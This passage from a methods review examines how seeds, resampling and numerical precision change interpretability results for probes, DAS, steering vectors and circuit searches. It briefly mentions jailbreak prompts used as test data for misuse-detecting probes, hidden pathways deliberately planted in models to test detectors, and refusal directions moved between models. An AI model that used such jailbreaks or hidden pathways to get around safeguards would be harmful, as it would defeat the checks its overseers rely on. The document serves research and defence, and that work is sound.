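To measure the effect of selection, Kramár and colleagues compared the chosen probe with the one whose validation loss was the median of the 100. The chosen probe's test loss was lower by 0.008 on average across designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. A few designs must therefore have gained much more than the rest. Some of them had test losses that varied greatly between seeds.

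The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. Among the median probes, test loss was 0.064 for the linear probe with averaging and 0.025 for the best design. Kramár and colleagues describe this difference of 0.039 as more than 13 times the gain from choosing a seed. That ratio uses the median gain; with the average gain, it is about five. They also chose the best design by its test loss, which makes it look slightly better than it is. Their advice to work on the design before searching over seeds still holds.

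Choosing a seed lowered the linear probe's test loss only from 0.064 to 0.062, as expected for a probe with a convex training objective.

The probe with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen probe. Selection bias explains part of that gap. But Kramár and colleagues judge that seeds cause more uncertainty in their results than the limited size of the test set does, so many of the differences between probes are probably real.

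The validation set was poorly suited to finding those better probes. It contained short harmless prompts and short attacks, while the test set had nine kinds of data, including very long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Because the validation set had no long prompts, validation scores didn't reflect how well a probe handled them. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen probe closer to the best one. Scoring the probe that did best on the test set again on new prompts would show how much of its lead was due to luck.

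### Comparing the best of 100 with the best of 100

When the seed is tuned like any other setting, a comparison of two probe designs has to include the selection of the seed. Kramár and colleagues ask how often design A would win if somebody trained 100 new probes of each design, picked the probe with the lowest validation loss from each set, and compared the test losses of those two probes.

Repeating all that training many times would take a lot of compute, so they use the bootstrap. Each trained probe has a validation loss and a test loss. They draw 100 of these pairs with replacement from the existing 100, find the pair with the lowest validation loss, and record its test loss. Doing this many times for both designs gives two distributions of test loss to compare.

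The design they selected for further work takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It beat both linear probes in every resample and an ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, in more than 99.6%. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for writing and improving programs, in only 51%, which is no basis for preferring either. A variant of the selected design beat the attention probe in more than 91% of resamples. They count this as statistically significant too, although the usual threshold is 95%.

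An ordinary bootstrap works badly for this purpose because it selects the same few probes in most resamples. A draw of 100 probes from 100 with replacement includes any particular probe with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The probe with the lowest validation loss is therefore selected in 63% of resamples, the one with the second-lowest in 23%, and the one with the third-lowest in 9%. The test losses of these three probes make up 95% of the distribution, and if they happen to be close together, the confidence interval will be far too narrow.

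In an appendix on error bars, Kramár and colleagues repair this by smoothing:

1. Discard probes whose training failed.
2. Convert each test loss t to log(t/(1 − t)), so that later steps cannot push it below 0 or above 1.
3. Fit a smooth two-dimensional distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses, using kernel density estimation. Sampling from it amounts to picking one of the trained probes at random and shifting both its numbers by a small random amount.
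4. Draw as many artificial probes as there were real ones, choose the one with the lowest validation loss, and convert its test loss back.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The artificial probes can have validation losses lower than any real probe's, and the winner's test loss can take any value near those observed. But the interval then depends on the size of the random shifts, which is set here by Scott's rule. With 100 points in two dimensions, the rule normally gives shifts with a standard deviation almost half that of the losses, so some of the interval's width comes from the smoothing.

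A few of the resulting error bars lie almost entirely below the reported test loss. In these cases, the chosen probe had a higher test loss than a probe chosen from another 100 seeds typically would.

The head-to-head win rates seem to come from the unsmoothed bootstrap, because the paper describes them as based on empirical distributions, some of which do not overlap. If so, a figure like 99.6% depends mostly on three probes from each design. This hardly matters for the comparison with the linear probes, where the gap is wide, but the closer comparisons are less certain than they look.

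Neither bootstrap for the probes resamples the test prompts, so the probes' intervals cover only the variation across the 100 seeds. The team also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests, and its interval covers only the variation from which prompts are in the test set. Comparing the two intervals is therefore not a proper test of whether the probe would beat Gemini on new prompts.

### Seeds in studies of smaller models

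With smaller models, researchers usually run three to five seeds, often to check results from a single seed. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) test whether models represent who will leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" and "John told Mary to leave". They have 48 sentences in three languages. For each sentence, they train a linear probe on the other 47 and test it on that sentence.

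This method uses every possible split, so a new seed can change only how each probe is trained, through the initial weights and possibly the order of the examples. Three seeds gave accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B. All three gave 0.625 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

A linear probe can vary this much because Lu and colleagues use no penalty on the weights and stop after 100 passes through the data, so training does not single out one of the many directions that separate the 47 training sentences. With plain gradient descent, any part of the initial weights at right angles to all the training activations never changes, but it can still affect the prediction for the sentence left out. This is not exactly true of Adam, the optimiser used in this study, because Adam rescales each number in the update, but without a penalty it is not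 pulled towards a single solution either.

The three probes for Llama each got 30 of 48 sentences right, but not necessarily the same 30, so the probes may differ.

The variation between seeds affects one of the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues report that in all seven models, the best probe does at least as well as a readout that applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation. For the original Gemma-4 E4B, both scored 0.604 in the main results, which use one seed. Averaged over three seeds, the probe scores only 0.569 even with the best combination of layer and token positions, while the readout stays at 0.604 because it has no training or seed. In the other six models, the best probe still does at least as well as the readout.

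Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.064 for the Gemma probe, which comes from dividing by the number of seeds. Dividing by one less than the number of seeds, as is usual, gives 0.079. With three seeds, this choice changes the result by more than a fifth.

Seeds tend to matter more when the test data differ from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDrift, a set of tests for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The tests measure how well a probe ranks answers by reliability, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. The main results use one seed, and an appendix repeats some of them with five. The table shows the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation for multi-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, SciQ is a set of science questions.

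| Training data | Middle layer, SciQ | Last layer, SciQ | Middle layer, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.01) |
| Nine other datasets | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.12) | 0.31 (0.03) |
| Summaries instead of questions | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.02 (0.18) | 0.22 (0.05) |

The appendix does not specify which random steps the seed controlled. If the seed selected the 1,800 training examples, these figures include variation in the data as well as in the probe's training.

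The main conclusion, that probes get much worse on unfamiliar data, holds for the averages over five seeds, but individual scores are less reliable. With one seed, the last-layer probe trained on summaries scored −0.33 on SciQ, which suggests that it systematically ranks bad answers above good ones. The average over five seeds is −0.02, which is chance level.

Averaging over three datasets reduces the standard deviation in the bottom row from 0.10 to 0.05. This is close to the 0.06 (0.10/√3) we would expect if all three datasets varied equally and a seed's results on each were independent. A seed that does well on one unfamiliar dataset may therefore have no advantage on the next, so tuning on a single dataset may not find a generally good seed.

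*The Confidence Manifold* reports the same pattern with seeds that change only the data splits. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of its 11 models. When probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B were applied to another dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a variation of 0.20 can determine whether a probe is useful.

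Results derived from a score can vary much more than the score itself. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* tracks when OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, starts to represent various properties. It defines the onset as the first checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over layers, reaches 70%. For moral judgements that depend on several words, the onset was at 4,000 training steps for two seeds and 7,000 for two others, each with a different data split. At the reported onset of 5,000 steps, the standard deviation of the accuracy was only 2.5 points, but accuracy was rising so slowly that small differences in it moved the onset by thousands of steps.

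The paper places this onset before the onset of grammatical correctness, which it measured at 6,000 steps with one seed. Two of the four seeds give the opposite order. In the paper's experiments on a larger model, the layer with the highest accuracy also varied across seeds. Researchers who report an onset or a best layer should therefore compute it for each seed and show the range.

### Description length as a steadier score

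Changing what the probe's score measures can also reduce the influence of seeds. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This takes fewer bits when the labels are easier to predict from the activations.

Their online code works as follows. Alice knows the labels and Bob does not, but both have the activations and have agreed on a probe, a training method and a seed. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using the probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until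 Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block. The sum covers all later labels yᵢ with their activations hᵢ, and p comes from the most recent probe trained before Alice sent that label. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a shorter message than one that reaches the same final accuracy slowly.

Voita and Titov applied this to parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a control task, they gave each word an arbitrary tag:

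| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Length, real tags (thousand bits) | Length, arbitrary tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the arbitrary tags than for the real ones, but the arbitrary tags have a much longer description. Layers 1 and 2 are so close in accuracy that a change of 0.2 points between seeds would be enough to make them tie, but their description lengths differ by 20%.

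Voita and Titov checked their results with five seeds and ten probe designs, and found description length more stable than accuracy. One likely reason is that the online code adds up results from ten probes trained on growing amounts of data, so chance variation in any one probe matters less. It also uses the predicted probabilities, which change gradually, whereas accuracy jumps whenever a prediction crosses 50%. A second method, which counts the information in the probe's weights directly, ranked the three layers in the same order.

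With the online code, Alice could also try 100 seeds in advance, use the one that gives the shortest message, and tell Bob which it was. This would add log₂100, or about seven, bits to the message. That is negligible in a message of 96,000 bits, so picking the best seed is legitimate here as long as the total includes the extra bits. The result still describes only these particular labels, so researchers still need a test set to find out how the probe performs on new examples.

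The computation required is modest because Voita and Titov roughly double the training data at each step, so the ten fits together use about as many examples as one fit on the whole dataset. Their first block is 0.1% of the data, which works for 950,000 labelled words but would be less than one example in a dataset of 400. Small datasets need blocks that are a larger share of the data, and the result then depends more on which examples come first.

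Later researchers treat the order of the data as noise and average over it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes an online code that updates the probe after each example, repeats the process on ten random reshuffles of the data, and reports the average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same procedure.

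### Different numbers from the same seed

Activations can vary even when the seed is fixed, because rounding errors depend on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can change with the number of texts that a graphics processor handles at once, so the same sentence can produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 and a batch of 16. Rounding errors are larger in number formats that keep fewer digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, float16 about three, and bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values than float16, two or three.

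Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probe scores on three models with four to eight billion parameters. The 768 linear and multi-layer probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe once, on activations computed with one batch size and format, then tested it on activations computed with the others. Rerunning the whole probe pipeline on the same stored activations reproduced every score exactly, so all the differences came from the language model's arithmetic.

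For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by 0.04 points on average and never by more than 0.47, which is five reviews out of 1,066. Probes that read text generated by the model changed more, by up to 2.35 points. Khatri also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs, using probes on the last layer:

| Token the probe reads | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
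|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changed verdicts come from changes in the generated text. When two possible next tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then differ. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size caused the two runs to diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In the 32-bit format, the same change altered none of the tokens compared and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

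Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because some verdicts become correct while others become wrong. At the 20th token, the number of changed verdicts was nearly nine times the net change in correct verdicts. The same can happen between seeds, so anyone replacing one probe with another of equal accuracy should check how often they agree on individual examples.

Khatri did not train the probes with different seeds and notes that this leaves no baseline for judging a change of 0.47 points. Other studies suggest that the change is small. In Lu and colleagues' study, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to six points between seeds, although they used only 48 sentences and a much harder task. Running several seeds at several precisions on the same task would show whether precision affects accuracy more than the seed does.

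One combination failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produces activations too large for float16, and every value from the middle layer onwards came out as "not a number". Checking for such values before training takes almost no time.

In an ordinary probing study, the simplest approach is to extract the activations once, store them, and train the probe on the stored copy with each seed. Differences between seeds then come only from training the probe. If the activations come from generated text, the researcher should save that text too and feed the same tokens back to the model whenever the activations must be recomputed.

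## Repeating interventions and circuit searches

Unlike probes on stored activations, interventions and circuit searches need new runs of the language model, so it pays to decide in advance which step to repeat:

| Method | What to redraw | What to keep fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | The starting direction | Sentence pairs and their order | Test scores and the angle between directions |
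| Steering vector | The examples that define it | Test prompts and strength | Effect on the test prompts and the angle between vectors |
| Circuit search | The examples | Scoring method and circuit size | Shared connections and how well each circuit reproduces the model |
| Random control | The random direction or components | Everything else | Where the real result falls among the controls |

Researchers can redraw one thing at a time to see where the variation comes from, or everything at once to see how far a second team's result might differ.

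### DAS from new starting directions

Five DAS runs with similar test scores may have found different directions. Researchers can check this with the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Its sign doesn't matter, because opposite directions define the same intervention. Two random directions in 512 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1, while the similarity between two runs that found the same direction should be close to 1. If DAS learns several dimensions at once, researchers should compare the subspaces, because different sets of vectors can span the same subspace.

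Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran DAS on these models with three seeds. The pathways have no effect on ordinary prompts but switch on when an intervention pushes the activations outside their normal range. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions had depended on them. They then tested how well several detectors could distinguish these successes from genuine ones, measuring each detector by its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

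No qualitative conclusion changed between seeds. The main detector's average AUC usually moved by a few hundredths. Some other scores moved more. For example, a variant of the detector scored between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on the seed, on the hardest kind of pathway in Qwen2.5-7B. Each seed changed the prompt split, the planted pathways and the starting direction of DAS together, so these results do not show how much the starting direction contributed.

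Liu and Chen also reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor. One detector's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and three others fell by 0.04 to 0.10. The number of successes that relied on a planted pathway also changed. They attribute these changes to numerical differences in DAS training and in a matrix decomposition.

These results do not show that the processor matters more than the seed, because the seed comparison averages up to eight configurations per seed, while the hardware comparison uses only one. If configurations vary independently, averaging over eight reduces the noise by a factor of almost three. Running that one configuration with several seeds on the same processor would give a fair comparison.

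Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that DAS found the model's own mechanism. In one of the tasks, the model must continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with the more easily detected kinds of pathway in place, 90% to 95% of its successes relied on these shortcuts with the first seed, and 92% to 96% did with two further seeds and a larger budget.

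A simple approximation shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and g the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. For small changes, a swap along direction a changes the output by

(Δ·a)(g·a)

The best a of length 1 points halfway between the directions of Δ and g, and its effect is (g·Δ + |g||Δ|)/2. If g·Δ is zero, copying the whole activation from source to base has no effect, but the best single direction still has an effect of |g||Δ|/2. This direction is unique apart from its sign, so runs from a hundred starting points would all tend towards it. Different seeds would then give about the same effect, even though the model does not produce that effect when it processes either sentence normally.

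Comparing DAS with a swap of the whole activation is therefore a useful check in addition to varying the seeds. Liu and Chen also tried to fix the problem in GPT-2 by penalising DAS for pushing later layers away from their normal activity. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the easily detected pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

### Steering vectors from new examples

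Most steering methods learn from pairs of examples, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). One example in each pair shows the intended behaviour, and the other shows its opposite or its absence. If the steering vector is the difference in means between the two, it varies only with the choice of examples. How much it varies depends on how well the pairs agree. If the activation differences of two single pairs have an average cosine similarity of c, vectors from two separate sets of n pairs have a similarity of about

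nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, this is 0.53 for sets of 10 pairs and 0.92 for sets of 100. With c = 0.03, sets of 100 reach only 0.76.

Even a stable vector can have unreliable effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on 250 examples with several types of prompt. Every type shifted the average preference towards the intended answer, but 29% to 43% of the test examples moved the opposite way. New training examples would not reveal this problem, because the same vector affects different test prompts differently. Braun and colleagues also found that c, the average similarity of the activation differences in the training data, predicts the size and reliability of the effect. c is therefore worth reporting, because it indicates how many pairs a vector needs and whether the vector is likely to work.

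Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measured how a direction's effect on behaviour changes with the examples used to define it. They built directions in one model and transferred them to another through a linear map between the two models' activations. One direction makes a model refuse requests, one picks out correct answers and one detects positive film reviews. They used five seeds, and for each they redrew the examples that define the directions, the data used to fit the map and the random controls.

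The table compares the spread over seeds with the uncertainty from the choice of models. The refusal and science rows give the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own direction. The review rows give the difference in accuracy from the second model's own probe, in points.

| Direction and prompts added to the map's general data | Mean | 95% interval over models | Range of the five seeds |
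|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, none | 54 | 37 to 70 | 53 to 55 |
| Refusal, 16 per class | 102 | 99 to 107 | 99 to 108 |
| Refusal, 256 per class | 102 | 99 to 106 | 101 to 104 |
| Science questions, 10 | 43 | 8 to 69 | 14 to 65 |
| Science questions, 200 | 88 | 66 to 101 | 84 to 95 |
| Film reviews, 10 | −4.1 | −8.2 to −1.0 | −5.7 to −2.2 |
| Film reviews, 100 | −1.3 | −2.8 to 0.1 | −7.4 to 1.6 |
| Film reviews, 256 | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 | −2.4 to 1.5 |

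For refusal and science questions, the choice of models affects the results more than the seed does, except with very few added prompts, where the two spreads are similar. Armstrong and colleagues average over the seeds before they resample the models, so their intervals leave out the variation between seeds. With 100 or 256 film reviews, however, results from different seeds differ by more than the width of the interval. Someone who repeated the study once with 256 reviews could easily get a result outside it.

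Runs can also occasionally fail even when the average is high. With 16 added prompts per class, the refusal direction recovered 102% of the effect on average over 500 runs, but only 44% in the worst run. Most of the weakest runs used Llama-3.2-1B as the target model. That model's own refusal direction has a small effect, which is the denominator of the percentage, so the percentage varies more.

Repetition also uncovered a sampling mistake. The run with the first seed used the first few reviews in the list instead of a random sample, and these were all positive. Its curve had an odd shape that did not appear with any other seed. Researchers using only one seed might have tried to explain that shape.

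Armstrong and colleagues also built directions from small sets of examples and applied them in the same model, which is closer to ordinary steering. A refusal direction built from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts had 97% of the effect of one built from 128 of each. For science questions, 10 labelled examples gave only 70% of the gain from 50. The number of examples needed depends on the concept, so a sample size that works for refusal may be too small for other concepts.

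### Circuits on resampled data

A circuit search adds a further step that can magnify noise. It scores thousands of connections and keeps a few, so a small change in the scores can replace part of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues follow the noise through this process, starting with the score of a single connection, or edge, on a single example. For an edge e, an input x and a contrasting input x′, the score is

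S(e) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

Here Y measures the model's output, for instance how strongly it prefers the right answer. If the preference is 3.0 normally and 2.4 after the intervention, the score is −0.6.

Méloux and colleagues measure how much an edge's score varies between examples with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. For example, scores of −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9 have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so their coefficient is 0.5. A coefficient of 0.5 was also typical for exact scores in GPT-2 small. Coefficients were often above 1 for edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies a gradient by the change in the activation instead of rerunning the model for every edge.

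The circuit depends on each edge's average effect over many examples. If the coefficient of variation is 1, an average over 100 examples has a standard error of 10% of its value, which is precise enough to separate an important edge from a useless one. Edges with similar effects near the cut-off are harder to rank. If the true effects of two edges differ by 5% and their errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher 36% of the time with 100 examples and 13% of the time with 1,000.

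To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must continue a phrase like "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap samples, on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

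| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
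| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Overall mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. An index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.8 means they share 89%.

GPT-2's perfect score on agreement is weak evidence of stability, because under most settings the circuit for that task is a single edge. The mean for paraphrases leaves out agreement, so the overall means are not directly comparable. On the five combinations that all three columns cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

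Méloux and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first two columns that circuits depend heavily on the particular sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to shifts in the data. This reading may be wrong, because a bootstrap sample of n examples is about as noisy as a new sample of n examples, so the two procedures should give similar results on the same kind of data.

The circuits' errors also suggest that the bootstrap data and the new datasets differed in some other way, probably in size or content. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For Llama on IOI, it averaged 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, a larger gap than redrawing examples should produce. The bootstrap results still show that circuits can change a great deal between samples, but they do not show that new datasets are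 safer.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to reduce this instability by improving the scores. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input from x′ to x in small steps. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then add up the results:

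score = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first step and from 1 to 10 in the second, and the gradients are 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 10 × 3 = 30. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 14. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much the output changes if each is held at its old value. EAP-IG does not always do so.

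They tested CEAP and EAP-IG on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each template, they found circuits on four subsets of 1,000 examples and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. Four subsets give only a rough estimate of the overlap, because the six comparisons reuse the same four circuits.

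### Changing the settings of the search

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. On Greater-Than with Llama Instruct, they tried seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the most typical one. They found that circuit, which had 28 edges, by summing the scores and replacing activations with their dataset average. When they instead used the median of the scores and took the replacement activations from a contrasting input, they found a circuit with 10 edges, and its Jaccard index with the typical circuit was only 0.086.

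The circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, so together they contained 10 + 28 − 3 = 35 distinct edges, and the index was 3/35, or 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. Reporting that 3 of the smaller circuit's 10 edges appear in the larger one makes the disagreement easier to judge. Fixing the same number of edges for both circuits before comparing them avoids the effect of size.

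The choice of contrasting input also affects which circuit a search finds. In Méloux and colleagues' noise experiments on GPT-2 small, the circuit changed as they increased the noise, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2. Some of this change is legitimate, because changing the amount of noise somewhat changes what the experiment tests. Researchers should therefore state how they made the contrasting inputs and show results for more than one strength.

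Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their results, only GPT-2's one-edge circuit meets this criterion. A fixed threshold also favours large circuits, because the index approaches 1 as a circuit grows to include the whole model. Plotting the index against the number of edges, as Wu and colleagues do, is more informative.

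A list of how often each edge appears can also be more useful than a single index. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 92%. A researcher could defend a claim about that last edge even though the circuits vary widely.

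### Why paraphrasing seems to give opposite results

Paraphrases gave the highest circuit overlap in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues, however, found almost no overlap between circuits for certain templates. They cite an earlier version of the Méloux paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

Wu and colleagues compare circuits found separately for each of 1,000 examples. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the examples fall into two groups of templates, and circuits overlap substantially within a group but share almost nothing across groups. Méloux and colleagues instead average the scores over a whole dataset before choosing the edges, so the circuits they compare may already combine several mechanisms.

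Suppose a model uses ten edges for one template and ten different edges for another. Circuits for two single examples, one from each template, then have a Jaccard index of 0. If every dataset contains an equal mix of both templates, averaging can return the same 20 edges each time, and the index between datasets is 1. Both results would be correct, but the second would not show that the model does the task in two ways.

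The tasks may also contribute to the difference. Wu and colleagues illustrate the split with subject-verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrasing test. Some of the agreement templates end in the noun that determines the verb, while others require the model to carry information from an earlier noun. The model could plausibly use different edges for these two kinds of template. Milder paraphrases, such as replacing one word, might not change the circuit.

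Researchers can test this explanation directly by running the search separately on each template, with many examples for each. Those who already hold out whole templates for testing have the data they need. If the circuits differ, researchers should report one circuit per template instead of an average.

Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that because people can phrase a task in endless ways, a complete circuit for it may be impossible to find, and changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new phrasings. In one example, they tried to encourage plural verbs by using a circuit from another sentence, but the model shifted towards singular verbs. Still, their agreement templates formed only two groups, so the number of mechanisms may grow much more slowly than the number of phrasings.

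They also used two coding tasks to test whether models with mostly zero weights use fewer mechanisms. In models with fewer non-zero weights, the circuits for different templates overlapped more. But the circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may simply have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

### Variation between single examples

A circuit that reproduces a model well on average can score terribly on individual examples. Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

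U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is how much the output changes between the contrasting input and the original one. In one example, U reached about 20, although the circuits for most other examples of the same template scored well.

Extreme values like this come mainly from dividing by a small number. Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The difference is 0.20, and dividing it by 0.01 gives a U of 20. If the model's output on another example changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.50, the difference is larger, at 0.30, but U is only 0.375. In tests on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Wu and colleagues found that U tends to be highest where the full model's output changes little, while the plain difference tends to grow with that change.

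Division is only part of the explanation. When the response is strong, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges outside the circuit contribute only slightly more. A small circuit therefore captures a larger share of the total than it does when the response is weak.

By this argument, the variable edge scores may also be less worrying. If the important edges all have larger effects on the same examples, each has a high coefficient of variation, but their order may hardly change. The estimates of how often two edges swap places would then be too high, because they assume independent errors.

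The variation in U does matter when researchers average it over examples, because a few near-zero denominators can dominate the average. Summing the responses over all examples before dividing gives a steadier score. Examples where the plain difference is large still need attention, even when the variation in U is harmless.

### Different circuits with the same score

If two searches return circuits that share few edges but reproduce the model's behaviour equally well, the search may have failed, or the model may have more than one sufficient mechanism.

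Redundancy makes the second possibility plausible. If two paths carry the same information and either is enough, a circuit with only the first path and a circuit with only the second can both be faithful. Each circuit is evidence that its parts can do the task, but not that the model depends on those parts alone. Removing the paths from the full model, first separately and then together, would reveal the redundancy, because the behaviour would survive until both were gone.

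Méloux and colleagues distinguish this lack of a unique answer from ordinary noise, but say their experiments cannot fully separate the two. More data would help, because if noise is the cause, circuits from separate samples should become more alike as the samples grow. If the circuits instead settle into a few distinct groups, the task probably has several valid circuits, or the dataset mixes several tasks. The Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small sometimes form separate clusters, which fits this explanation, although a few edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

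Equal scores can also mean that the circuits have little effect on the output. On Greater-Than with Llama Instruct, five of the seven settings gave circuits of 10 to 23 edges. All five had the same circuit error, 0.20, and the same distance from the full model's output probabilities to two significant digits. On IOI, five circuits of 3 to 12 edges had an error of 0.69. Such different circuits would probably not match so closely if their edges had much influence on the output, and an empty circuit might score just as well.

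MIB's faithfulness formula subtracts the score of the empty circuit as a baseline. A random circuit of the same size would be another useful baseline. Two circuits are rival explanations only if both clearly beat these baselines on new examples. In that case, a paper should report both circuits and the edges they share.

### New draws for random controls

A random control shows what would happen if the researcher had picked a direction or a set of components by chance. Researchers often use a single random draw, which may be unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads (units within a layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens) behind induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text contains A followed by B and later another A, the model should predict B. Xu removed the heads that seemed responsible and,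 as a control, removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

The original control used one seed. Xu later repeated it with eight more on three models that use about one billion parameters per token:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original control | Mean of eight controls | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65% to 28.30% |
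| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85% to 15.60% |

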